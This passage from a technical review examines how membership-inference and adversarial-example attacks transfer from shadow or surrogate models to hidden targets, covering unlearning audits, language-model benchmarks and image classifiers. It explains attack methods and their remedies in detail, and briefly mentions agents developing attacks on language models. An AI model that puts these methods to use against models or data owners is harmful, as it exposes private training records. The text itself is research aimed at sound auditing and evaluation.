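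The final attack should also differ from any attack that the owner used to tune the unlearning method. Grimes and colleagues chose each method's settings in 100 trials, scored on how close a membership attack's accuracy came to 50% and how accurate the model remained. This is a reasonable way to choose settings, but it produces selection optimism on the owner's side, because the same attack will probably fail on the chosen model whether or not the model has forgotten the records.

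The controls also help estimate how much remaining data an audit could miss. Suppose the attack has an AUC of 0.80 on records that are fully intact and 0.50 on records that are fully forgotten. If a share $r$ of the removed records is fully intact and the rest are fully forgotten, the AUC over the whole set is $0.50+0.30r$. With 200 removed and 200 never-used records, the standard error near chance is about 0.03, so the AUC has to reach about 0.56 to be distinguishable from chance. The attack could therefore find nothing even if nearly a fifth of the removed records were fully intact.

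## Language models, where shadow models are rarely affordable

An owner who can't afford to retrain a language model for one deletion can't afford to train many shadow copies of it. Training GPT-4 is estimated to have cost over $100 million, so training 128 shadow models of that size for LiRA would cost more than $12.8 billion. Auditors therefore develop their attacks on cheaper substitutes. Some train much smaller models, which may memorise less or more than the target does. Others use a public model with known training data, though its outputs may relate to membership differently than the target's do. Still others fit the attack to texts already labelled as members and non-members, but the two sets may differ in ways unrelated to whether the target was trained on them.

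A language model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of one. Its loss on a text is usually the average of its losses on the text's tokens. Perplexity, another common measure, is the exponential of that average, so it ranks texts in the same order.

### Smaller models

Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test of LiRA on language models, reported in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*. They trained over 4,000 models with the GPT-2 architecture and between 10 million and 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), using texts from C4, a large collection of web pages. For each main attack, they trained 128 shadow models of the target's size, each on a random half of a pool of texts. LiRA used the loss as its score.

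Each model in the results below was trained for one pass over its training texts, with about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio commonly used to get the best model from a fixed amount of compute.

| Parameters | Training texts | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.5 million | 0.592 |
| 44 million | 2.2 million | 0.620 |
| 85 million | 4.25 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 7 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 15.1 million | 0.689 |
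| 489 million | 24.4 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 30.2 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 50.9 million | 0.553 |

An auditor who used the attack's result on the 85-million-parameter model to predict its result on the largest one would overestimate the attack's success by 0.15. Hayes and colleagues had expected roughly equal results at every size and have no firm explanation for why they varied. When they instead trained every model on the same 8.3 million texts, larger models were consistently easier to attack. Results from a small model can therefore be too high or too low for a larger one, depending on whether the training data grew with the model.

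Shrinking the data as well makes the error much larger if the shadow model is trained on the same small set of texts several times. An attack on a 140-million-parameter model trained on about 524,000 texts had an AUC of 0.604 after one pass, 0.864 after two and nearly 1 after 13. Almost any attack would score well on a model trained for that many passes, but developers of large models often make only one pass through most of their data.

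Choices that worked on image classifiers may not work on language models either. On the 140-million-parameter model, LiRA's AUC was 0.678 with the loss as its score and 0.576 with the model's raw outputs averaged over the text. The best attack also depends on how many shadow models the auditor can train. Hayes and colleagues compared LiRA with RMIA, which divides the target's score on a text by the average score from the shadow models, then counts how many other texts have a lower ratio. With four shadow models, RMIA had an AUC of 0.643 and LiRA 0.594. With 64, LiRA had 0.678 and RMIA 0.658. Going from 128 to 256 shadow models raised LiRA's AUC by only 0.2%.

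### The same text on 64 target models

Even shadow models with the right size and training recipe leave most individual predictions uncertain. Hayes and colleagues trained 128 models on random halves of a pool of 16.8 million texts, then attacked each model using the other 127 as shadow models. Each text was in the training data of about 64 targets. For each of those targets, they recorded the probability that LiRA would classify the text as a member, where 0.5 corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.

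The probability averaged 0.543 over all texts, barely above a guess. For a single text, it varied between targets with an average standard deviation of 0.143. If a text has this mean and standard deviation and its values follow a bell curve, LiRA calls it a member on about 62% of the targets that trained on it. A fair coin flipped once for each of 64 targets would land heads between 38% and 62% of the time in about 95% of trials. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, the later version of the study, concludes that many decisions are statistically indistinguishable from a coin flip.

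All 128 models shared a recipe, so mismatch explains none of this. They differed in which other texts they trained on and in the order of training, and texts seen late in training tend to be easier to detect. The target also changes here, whereas the image experiments on coverage and stability kept it fixed and changed only the attack. An auditor who tests a text on a model trained with the target's exact recipe therefore still learns little about how detectable that text is on the target.

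LiRA was more accurate on the texts it scored highest, but not accurate enough to justify accusing anyone. The pool held about 14 million texts, half of them members. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest scores on a 140-million-parameter model, 713 were members. If only one text in ten in the pool were a member, the same attack's precision would fall from 71% to about 22%.

### Public models

Many commercial models return only text, so an attacker can't compute their loss. *Towards Label-Only Membership Inference Attack against Pre-trained Large Language Models* (2025) uses a public model to get around this. Its attack, PETAL, scores how close in meaning the tokens that a model generates are to the real ones. On the public model, the attacker can also see the true token probabilities, and fits a regression that predicts them from the similarity scores. The attacker then applies the regression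 to the target's similarity scores to estimate the text's perplexity, and classifies the text as training data if the estimate is low enough.

The paper argues that differences between the two models matter little, because the public model is used only to estimate the relationship between similarity and probability. This is more plausible for ranking texts than for setting a cut-off. If the fitted relationship is a straight line, a text's estimated perplexity depends only on its average similarity score, so every public model would produce the same ranking, but a wrong line would still put the cut-off in the wrong place.

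An auditor can also test existing attacks on a public model with known training data before using one on a closed model. The test requires members and non-members that differ only in whether the model trained on them.

### Classifiers that never query the model

The easiest non-members to find are texts written after the model's training ended, but they may also cover new subjects. WikiMIA, a widely used benchmark, takes Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as members and articles from after 2023 as non-members, so an attack can score well just by telling newer articles from older ones.

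A blind classifier, such as the picture-only one in Tran and colleagues' experiments, tests for this by trying to separate the two sets without querying the target. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which a blind classifier that only counted words identified 94.7% of WikiMIA's members at an FPR of 5%. The best published attack on that benchmark did far worse, although it had access to the model.

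Using texts of the same age doesn't always solve the problem. MIMIR, the benchmark that agents used to search for OPT signals, takes its non-members from a held-out part of the Pile and removes those that overlap too much with the training texts. It doesn't filter the members this way, so common boilerplate disappears only from the non-members, and blind classifiers have reached an AUC of 0.86 on some parts of the benchmark.

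Chen, Han and Miyao (2025) suspect that such differences explain why published attacks succeed in some settings and do no better than guessing in others. They argue that a single choice of texts can't represent a vast training collection.

#### CheckMIABench

Wang and colleagues use the order of training to choose comparable members and non-members. The developers of Pythia, a family of public language models, shuffled the data before training and published copies of the models saved at many stages. If an auditor attacks the copy saved at step 97,000, texts used before that step are members and texts scheduled for later are non-members. Because the order was random, the two sets have the same mix of dates and sources.

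Pythia's full training made about 1.5 passes through the data, and step 97,000 comes near the end of the first. The non-members must come from the small part of the first pass that follows that step. Anyone who copies the design but draws them from the second pass will be comparing members with other members, and every attack will appear to fail.

The blind classifiers did no better than chance on this split. Four ways of representing the text, from word counts to the outputs of another language model, gave AUCs between 0.490 and 0.505, with standard errors of 0.013. Each AUC was the highest from three classifiers trained on thousands of texts, so this is a fairly demanding check.

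The real attacks found hardly more. Wang and colleagues ran six attacks on five Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and all 30 AUCs fell between 0.487 and 0.513. One result stood out at a low false-positive rate. MoPe, which adds random noise to the model's weights and measures how the loss changes, caught 2.5% of members at an FPR of 1% on the smallest model. On larger ones its advantage shrank:

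| Parameters | MoPe's TPR at 1% FPR | MoPe's AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 70 million | 2.5% | 0.487 |
| 160 million | 1.5% | 0.495 |
| 410 million | 1.4% | 0.504 |
| 1 billion | 1.5% | 0.495 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.6% | 0.493 |

An auditor who had used the 70-million-parameter model as a surrogate would have picked MoPe and gained nothing from it on the largest model. MoPe's lead on the small model may be due to selection optimism rather than model size. The standard errors imply that the test used about 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, so MoPe's 2.5% means it identified 25 members, where guessing would identify ten. If all 30 results were independent and no attack worked, the best result would still reach 25 about one time in six.

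### OLMo-Detect

CheckMIABench contains no attacks fitted to labelled texts, but *OLMO-DETECT* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) compares fitted and unfitted attacks on OLMo 2, a family of language models with fully public training data. Its benchmark covers nine domains, including web pages, academic papers, program code, school maths problems and chat transcripts. The texts come from all three stages of OLMo 2's training: a long pre-training stage, a shorter mid-training stage on selected data, and post-training, which teaches the model to follow instructions.

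Each domain has between 113 and 1,040 members and the same number of non-members from the same source. Shi and colleagues kept a non-member only if fewer than 20% of its 13-token sequences appeared in the training data. They then searched the training data for members that, as a set, matched the non-members in word frequencies and total length, and in dates and quality scores where these applied. A blind word-counting classifier had an average AUC between 0.48 and 0.52 in every domain.

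That check is weaker than the one in CheckMIABench, because a classifier can learn little from a few hundred texts. The overlap filter, like MIMIR's, also applies only to non-members. It removes those that share long phrases with the training data, so the remaining non-members have rarer phrasing, which counting single words won't reveal. Some of the success of the attacks below could therefore come from this difference in phrasing.

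#### Attacks trained on the right and the wrong texts

Shi and colleagues set aside about a tenth of each domain to train supervised attacks. They trained each attack twice, once on the domain it would be tested on and once on the other eight. Both times the labels came from the target model, so only the kind of text differed.

The strongest of the three supervised attacks builds on CAMIA, which tracks how perplexity changes across parts of a text. Chang, Shamsabadi and colleagues introduced CAMIA in *Context-Aware Membership Inference Attacks against Pre-trained Large Language Models*. CAMIA also has an untrained version. Another supervised attack, MIA-Tuner, fine-tunes the target on the labelled texts. The untrained reference is Zlib, which divides a text's loss by the text's size after compression with the standard program of the same name. This corrects for repetitive text, which has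 a low loss whether or not the model trained on it.

| Attack | Training texts | AUC, 1 billion parameters | AUC, 32 billion parameters | Average over four sizes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zlib | None | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| CAMIA | None | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.65 |
| CAMIA | Same domain | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| CAMIA | Other eight domains | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.61 |
| MIA-Tuner | Same domain | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
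| MIA-Tuner | Other eight domains | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

Compared with the untrained version of CAMIA, training on matching texts raised the AUC by 0.03, and training on other kinds of text lowered it by 0.04. An auditor without matching texts would therefore have done better not to train it. The loss is probably real, because an average over the nine domains has a standard error of about 0.01 with this many texts, and all three versions were tested on the same texts.

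With a tenth of each domain for training, the attack trained on the other eight domains did worse than the same-domain attack, even though it had about eight times as much data. It learned from about 250 members and 250 non-members on average, while the same-domain attack had about 30 of each. A shortage of training data therefore can't explain the gap.

The third supervised attack, FSD, fine-tunes the target model on known non-members and measures how much each text's score changes. In both settings, it did worse than the untrained scores it was meant to improve, by an average of 0.04.

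Shi and colleagues also conclude that matching labels add little beyond what untrained attacks already find, but their follow-up test suggests otherwise. When they raised the share of each domain used for training from 10% to 50%, the AUC of the trained CAMIA rose by between 0.04 and 0.06. Added to its average of 0.68, that would put it clearly ahead of Zlib. Training seems to help an auditor who has a few hundred labelled texts of the right kind, which an outsider will rarely have.

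Zlib's tie with the best trained attack also makes untrained attacks look better than they generally are. Zlib was the best of 15 untrained attacks, which averaged 0.58, below the 0.61 of CAMIA trained on the wrong domains. An auditor who picked an untrained attack at random would usually have done no better than one who trained CAMIA on the wrong domains. But Zlib led or tied at every model size, and an auditor can learn that from public models without fitting anything.

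#### Why the kind of text matters so much

Attacks were far more successful on maths problems written or collected for training than on anything else. The stronger attacks averaged an AUC of 0.86 on the benchmark's three sets of these problems, compared with 0.59 on the other texts. Zlib reached 0.99 on one of the three, GSM8K, against the 32-billion-parameter model. Hayes and colleagues present their results, all below 0.7 under typical training conditions, as an upper bound for weaker attacks. That bound evidently holds for ordinary web pages but not for every kind of training text.

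Some signals change direction between domains. An attack called ReCaLL puts a known non-member before the tested text, which is supposed to disturb the model's predictions more for members. On GSM8K, the extra text instead acts as a worked example and improves the predictions for members, which gives an AUC of 0.10. An auditor who tuned the attack on GSM8K would reverse the score and get 0.90, but on the pre-training domains the reversed score would have an average AUC of 0.47 instead of 0.53.

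Badly chosen test texts can distort the results even of attacks that need no fitting. For seven domains, Shi and colleagues replaced the matched members with randomly chosen ones and kept the non-members. On web pages about maths, plain perplexity's AUC rose by 0.29 and Zlib's fell by 0.31, possibly because the random members were more repetitive, which lowers the loss but also shrinks the compressed text. An auditor comparing attacks on the mismatched texts would have chosen perplexity over Zlib for reasons unrelated to membership.

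In the few cases that Shi and colleagues could check, changing the model mattered less than changing the texts. They ran the five best untrained attacks on three models from other developers that had trained on some of the same web text. Each attack's AUC was within 0.04 of its AUC on an OLMo 2 model of similar size. But all of these AUCs were between 0.51 and 0.64, so they had little room to differ. On GSM8K, where detection was easy, the five attacks' average AUC rose from 0.87 on the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 to 0.97 on OLMo 3, its successor of the same size.

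### Claims about a closed model

Suppose a newspaper wants to know whether a company trained a closed model on its articles. The newspaper has no shadow models, and its only known non-members are articles published after the model was trained. High membership scores for the older articles would not be enough to show that the model was trained on them, because a blind classifier, which never sees the model's outputs, could probably also tell old articles from new ones.

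The newspaper would have a much stronger case if, before the training, it had prepared a batch of articles, published a random half and kept the rest private. The random choice plays the same role as the shuffle in CheckMIABench. If the published half scores clearly higher on the model, the newspaper can claim that the model was trained on at least some of those articles, or copies of them. With $n$ articles in each half, the standard error of an AUC near chance is about $1/\sqrt{6n}$. Zlib's average AUC on pre-training text was 0.59, which is two standard errors above chance with about 80 articles per half. An attack with an AUC of 0.52 would need about 1,700 per half.

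The claim covers the batch, not any single article. A precision of 22% is too low to support an accusation about one text, and even that figure came from using 128 shadow models built to the target's own recipe. Setting the false-positive rate dependably for a closed model is still an unresolved problem, according to Hayes and colleagues, because it takes data or cooperation from the model's developer and the owners of the texts. A model also can't necessarily reproduce an article it was trained on. Hayes and colleagues estimated that an attacker would need about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the most exposed of their 713 correctly identified members.

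A failed attack is even weaker evidence. In CheckMIABench, six attacks couldn't reliably detect texts that the models had certainly trained on. Zlib and CAMIA also need token probabilities, which many closed models don't provide. The two prompt-based attacks in OLMo-Detect had average AUCs of 0.49, so a newspaper that used them and found nothing couldn't conclude that its articles weren't in the training data.

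## Adversarial examples tuned on substitute models

Attacks that have nothing to do with training records show the same transfer gap. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly so that a classifier gets it wrong, such as a photograph of a dog with faint added noise that the classifier labels "cat". An attacker who has the classifier's weights can calculate which changes to the pixels raise its loss. If the target is hidden, the attacker calculates them on a surrogate and hopes that the target will mislabel the altered picture too:

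$$\max_{x'}\ L_{\text{surrogate}}(x',y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad |x'_j-x_j|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } j$$

Here $x$ is the original picture, $y$ its correct label, $x'$ the altered picture, and $\varepsilon$ the largest change allowed to any pixel value $j$. The formula doesn't include the target model, so nothing in the search favors changes that would also fool that model.

### Why more optimisation can lower success on the target

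Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, ran dozens of these attacks on the same 1,000 pictures, mostly with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. An attack that changed all the pixels in a single step fooled the surrogate on 49.2% of the pictures and a hidden VGG-16 on 54.6%. With the same limit on the total change, an attack that took ten smaller steps, recalculating the direction each time, fooled the surrogate on 99.6% but the VGG-16 on only 36.5%. The ten-step attack also did worse than the single-step attack on all six other undefended networks.

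The averages that Wang and colleagues publish understate this loss because they count the surrogate as one of the 13 models under attack. Average success falls from 30.3% to 27.7% with the surrogate included, but from 28.7% to 21.7% without it.

The usual explanation is that the longer search overfits the surrogate. Classifiers trained on similar pictures rely on many of the same features, but each also has sensitivities of its own, which come from its architecture and its random starting point. A simple model shows how the second kind can crowd out the first. Suppose the attacker has a fixed budget and splits it between a shared direction, in amount $s$, and a direction that affects only the surrogate, in amount $p$, with $s^2+p^2=1$. The surrogate's confidence falls by $as+bp$ and the target's by $as$. The best split for fooling the surrogate is

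$$s=\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2}}$$

If $a$ is 1 and the search has found only a weak quirk, with $b=0.5$, then $s$ is 0.89 and the target's confidence falls by 0.89. If further steps uncover a stronger quirk, with $b=2$, the effect on the surrogate doubles from 1.12 to 2.24, while the effect on the target halves to 0.45. Real classifiers are much more complicated, but this model shows that an attack can become less effective on the target even though every step makes it more effective on the surrogate.

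Adversarial and membership attacks overfit in different ways. An adversarial attacker fits a change to one picture, often using a single surrogate. For a standard 224 × 224 colour image, that change consists of about 150,000 numbers. A membership attacker fits a decision rule, which may be a single cut-off, and applies it to every record. A universal adversarial attack falls between the two because it fits one change that has to work on many pictures. Adding pixels to an adversarial attack or records to a membership attack can't make up for having too few surrogate or shadow models.

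The adversarial attacker also knows the picture's correct label, so one query to the target shows whether the attack worked, while a membership attacker has no such way to check a guess.

Without that query, it is hard to predict whether an attack will succeed on a particular image. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021), Katzir and Elovici gave the attacker the target's architecture, training algorithm and training set, and kept only the weights secret. They made 100 adversarial examples from each of 1,000 images of handwritten digits and tried all 100,000 on 100 target models. The average success rate varied enormously from one original image to another. *Reasoning Inconsistencies and How to Mitigate Them in Deep Learning* (2025) cites their conclusion that nobody can reliably predict whether a given example will fool an unseen model. Similarly, in the language-model experiments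 on single texts, LiRA's prediction for a text often changed between targets trained with the same procedure.

### Four remedies

*Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) proposed attacking several surrogates at once. The attacker averages the surrogates' predicted probabilities and looks for a change that fools the average. A survey, *Adversarial Examples* (2017), explains the motive. Changes meant to cause any wrong label transferred much better than changes meant to cause a particular one, and the second kind needed help. In the simple model above, averaging $K$ surrogates with unrelated quirks gives

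$$s=\frac{a}{\sqrt{a^2+b^2/K}}$$

With $b=2$, four surrogates raise the effect on the target from 0.45 to 0.71. Surrogates of similar design share some quirks, so the real gain should be smaller.

In 2018, attackers adopted momentum, which makes each step of the search follow a running total of earlier directions as well as the current one. Directions that recur add up and those that flip from step to step largely cancel, so the search is less likely to get stuck on a local irregularity of the surrogate.

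The next method was to calculate the direction at each step on a randomly altered copy of the picture, such as one that is resized and padded. Augmentation in ordinary training uses the same idea. A change that depends on the surrogate's response to an exact arrangement of pixels stops working when the arrangement moves, so the search tends to find changes that still work on altered copies.

The fourth remedy is to choose or build a smoother surrogate. In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018) identified two main influences on transfer: the target's vulnerability and the surrogate's complexity. A complex surrogate has more irregularities for the search to exploit. Later attacks smooth the surrogate by stopping its training early, training it on softened labels or replacing abrupt activation functions with gradual ones.

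### How the remedies did in later tests

The results below come from the benchmark by Wang and colleagues. The last column gives the average of their figures for four transformer networks, none of which was a surrogate for these attacks. AWT smooths the surrogate by adjusting its weights, and OPS combines many random alterations of the image.

| Attack | Success on the surrogate | Average success on four transformers |
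|---|---|---|
| One step | 49.2% | 16.0% |
| Ten steps | 99.6% | 12.3% |
| Momentum | 99.9% | 22.8% |
| Momentum and smoother activation functions | 100.0% | 33.1% |
| Momentum and random resizing | 98.7% | 40.5% |
| Momentum and four surrogates | 99.7% | 54.4% |
| AWT | 98.6% | 74.5% |
| OPS | 99.8% | 94.8% |

All the multi-step attacks fool the surrogate almost every time, but their success rates on the transformers range from 12% to 95%, so the surrogate score is useless for choosing between them. The remedies also seem to work, and the best recent attacks seem to have nearly closed the gap on ordinary image classifiers.

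More elaborate ways of combining surrogates have added less. Wang and colleagues cite four methods that adapt the weights of the surrogates or otherwise regulate their gradients. In their results, one beats plain averaging by 0.3 percentage points over all 13 models and the other three do worse, which hardly supports their claim that such methods outperform plain averaging. The clear improvement came from a method that draws many slightly different versions of a surrogate, with an average of 74.1% against 66.8%.

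#### Unequal comparisons

A remedy's performance depends partly on how much computation the test allows it. *Revisiting Transferable Adversarial Images* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2023; since revised) compared five attacks based on input changes, giving each the same number of altered copies per step. Random resizing, the oldest of the five, performed best, and Admix, the newest, did very badly. But in the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, Admix beats random resizing on all four transformers.

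The number of copies probably explains much of the disagreement. Zhao and colleagues tested attacks with an Inception-v3 surrogate and a ResNet-50 target. A newer attack with 20 copies succeeded on 68.6% of pictures, compared with 65.4% for random resizing with one copy and 76.5% for random resizing with 20. Wang and colleagues fix ordinary attacks at ten steps but let each attack keep its other settings, so some of OPS's lead may also come from extra computation.

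The number of steps also affects how well an attack works on the target. Zhao and colleagues found that momentum attacks converge within about ten steps and that further steps can lower their success on the target. Most other kinds of attack needed more than ten. Stopping every attack at ten steps therefore favours momentum attacks in a comparison, while stopping them all much later puts momentum attacks at a disadvantage. Zhao and colleagues recommend plotting success on the target against the number of steps. An attacker without access to the target can plot success on a second surrogate instead.

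#### Rankings that depend on the target

Yu, Gu and colleagues (2023), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Transferability*, had already warned that researchers overestimated transfer by testing mainly on convolutional networks, the family that includes ResNet and VGG. They ran 12 attacks on 18 models of four types. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, the LinBP attack fooled VGG-16 on 91.5% of pictures and the SGM attack on 85.4%. On a small vision transformer, SGM did better, at 21.6% to LinBP's 15.2%. A third attack did worse than the plain attack on VGG-16 but about three times as well on a network that examines only selected patches of a picture.

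With random resizing and a vision transformer as the surrogate, 5.56% of their adversarial examples fooled all 18 models, one of which was the surrogate itself, although they state in their abstract that no single example transfers to all popular models. The very low success they report on transformers is also out of date, at least for attacks that aim for any wrong label. OPS fooled the four transformers about 95% of the time under the same limit on pixel changes.

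OPS loses most of that lead when the attacker wants a particular wrong label. Its average on the four transformers is then 23%, while L2T, an attack that learns which alterations to combine, drops only from 80% to 74%. An attacker who chose OPS for its score on the easier task would therefore do worse on this one than with L2T.

Defended models are harder to judge because they make more mistakes even without an attack. Zhao and colleagues tested a network that had been trained on adversarial examples to make it resistant. It mislabelled 22.2% of unaltered pictures and 22.1% of those altered by a plain attack, so the attack achieved nothing. Most of the remedies raised the error rate by at most three percentage points. One version of an attack that used a surrogate trained in a similar way fooled the network on 62.0% of pictures, though it did slightly worse than the plain attack on an ordinary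 DenseNet-121.

#### Prior knowledge of the target

In most of these tests, the surrogate and the target learned the same 1,000 classes from the same ImageNet pictures. Jalwana, Akhtar and colleagues (2025), in *On Transfer-based Universal Attacks in Pure Black-box Setting*, argue that this gives the attacker knowledge a real one wouldn't have. They collected about two million pictures from the web and trained surrogates on a few of the classes. They then trained a network to generate universal changes and measured how much these lowered the accuracy of three ImageNet models.

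| Surrogates | Accuracy drop, separate data and 24 classes | Accuracy drop, shared data and 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNet, DenseNet, one ResNet | 53.9% | 57.8% |
| MobileNet, DenseNet, two VGGs | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| MobileNet, DenseNet, two ResNets | 58.1% | 71.9% |

Shared data and classes raised the measured success by 4 to 14 points. This supports the claim that prior knowledge inflates transfer scores, but the effect of the data can't be separated from that of the number of classes, because both changed together. The number of classes clearly has an effect. With separate data throughout, attacks from the first set of surrogates lowered accuracy by 33.6% when the surrogates covered two classes, 40.3% with 14 and 53.9% with 24.

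Even the stricter test helped the attacker somewhat, because every set of surrogates in the table included at least two of the targets' families (ResNet, VGG and MobileNet). The attack would probably have been less effective against a target of an unfamiliar design. Still, it kept most of its effect with separate data, which makes it a real threat, and the loss was much smaller than the drop in LiRA's performance when a class is missing from its shadow data.

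*TransferBench*, a 2025 benchmark of attacks on several surrogates, covers 17 combinations of surrogates, targets and datasets, including robust targets. It finds that existing methods fail to generalise to the harder combinations. Some of these methods also query the target to refine their examples, but this brought little or no benefit. These findings are compatible with the high scores of OPS and AWT, since an attack can have a strong average over familiar networks and still fail on targets that differ more from the surrogates.

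### A method can transfer when its output does not

In *Claudini* (2026), agents developed attack methods on surrogate language models, and the methods also worked on held-out models. This is consistent with the pattern because the methods transferred, rather than individual attacks. A method is a procedure for calculating an attack and can be run afresh on each new model, whereas an adversarial picture is one result of running a procedure on one model. A procedure can therefore work very well on every model even if each result is useful only against the model the attacker used to calculate it. For example, the ten-step attack would probably fool VGG-16 almost every time if the attacker had VGG-16's weights.

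Membership attacks also consist of a method and an instance of it. LiRA, for example, is a method, and its fitted curves and cut-off are an instance. An attacker who moves to a new target should keep the method and refit the instance on shadow models built for that target. But a membership attacker can never refit on the target's labels, whereas the attacker on the held-out language models had full access to each new model. Good results for a method on models that allow refitting therefore don't predict how well an instance tuned on shadow models will do on a hidden target.

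### Which remedies carry over to membership attacks

Early stopping carries over directly from adversarial examples to membership attacks. Without using the target model, an adversarial attacker can stop the search when success on a second surrogate stops rising, and a membership attacker can stop training an attack classifier when its score on held-out shadow models stops rising.

Training shadow models with varied recipes is the privacy-attack equivalent of tuning adversarial examples on several substitute models. It suits attacks that apply one rule to all records better than it suits LiRA.

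The altered copies that LiRA queries only provide more measurements of the same record, so they are not a true counterpart of random changes to the input. A closer counterpart would alter the data the attacker learns the rule from. While fitting a classifier, the attacker could shift or stretch all the scores from one shadow model by the same random amount, so that the classifier can't rely on their exact level. This imitates the mismatch the attack will face on the target. It is only a suggestion, and the attacker would have to test it on shadow models trained with a recipe that was not used in the fitting.

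Momentum has no counterpart in LiRA, which estimates averages and spreads directly instead of searching step by step. A learned attack classifier may already use momentum, since optimisers for neural networks often include it, but there it mainly steadies training and does not correct for differences between the shadow models and the target.

Smoother surrogates are the one remedy that could do harm. The adversarial attacker needs only a useful direction, and the surrogate that provides it can be a poor copy of the target. When Zhao and colleagues attacked a DenseNet-121, the version of their surrogate with the highest transfer, 99.5%, classified only 34.9% of the pictures correctly and gave outputs further from the target's than any other version. (They describe a clear negative correlation between transfer and similarity, but two of the five modified versions improved transfer without changing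 the similarity at all.)

A shadow model has to reproduce the difference between members and non-members, and smoothing tends to shrink it. Suppose the target's scores average 5 on members and 3 on non-members, while a smoother shadow model's scores average 4 and 3.5, all with a standard deviation of 1. A cut-off of 5.83 gives a false-positive rate of 1% on the shadow model, but identifies only 20% of the target's members. A cut-off of 5.33 would give the same false-positive rate on the target and identify 37% of its members. In a membership attack, it is safer to simplify the rule, for example by sharing one variance across records, and to leave the shadow models as overfitted as the target.
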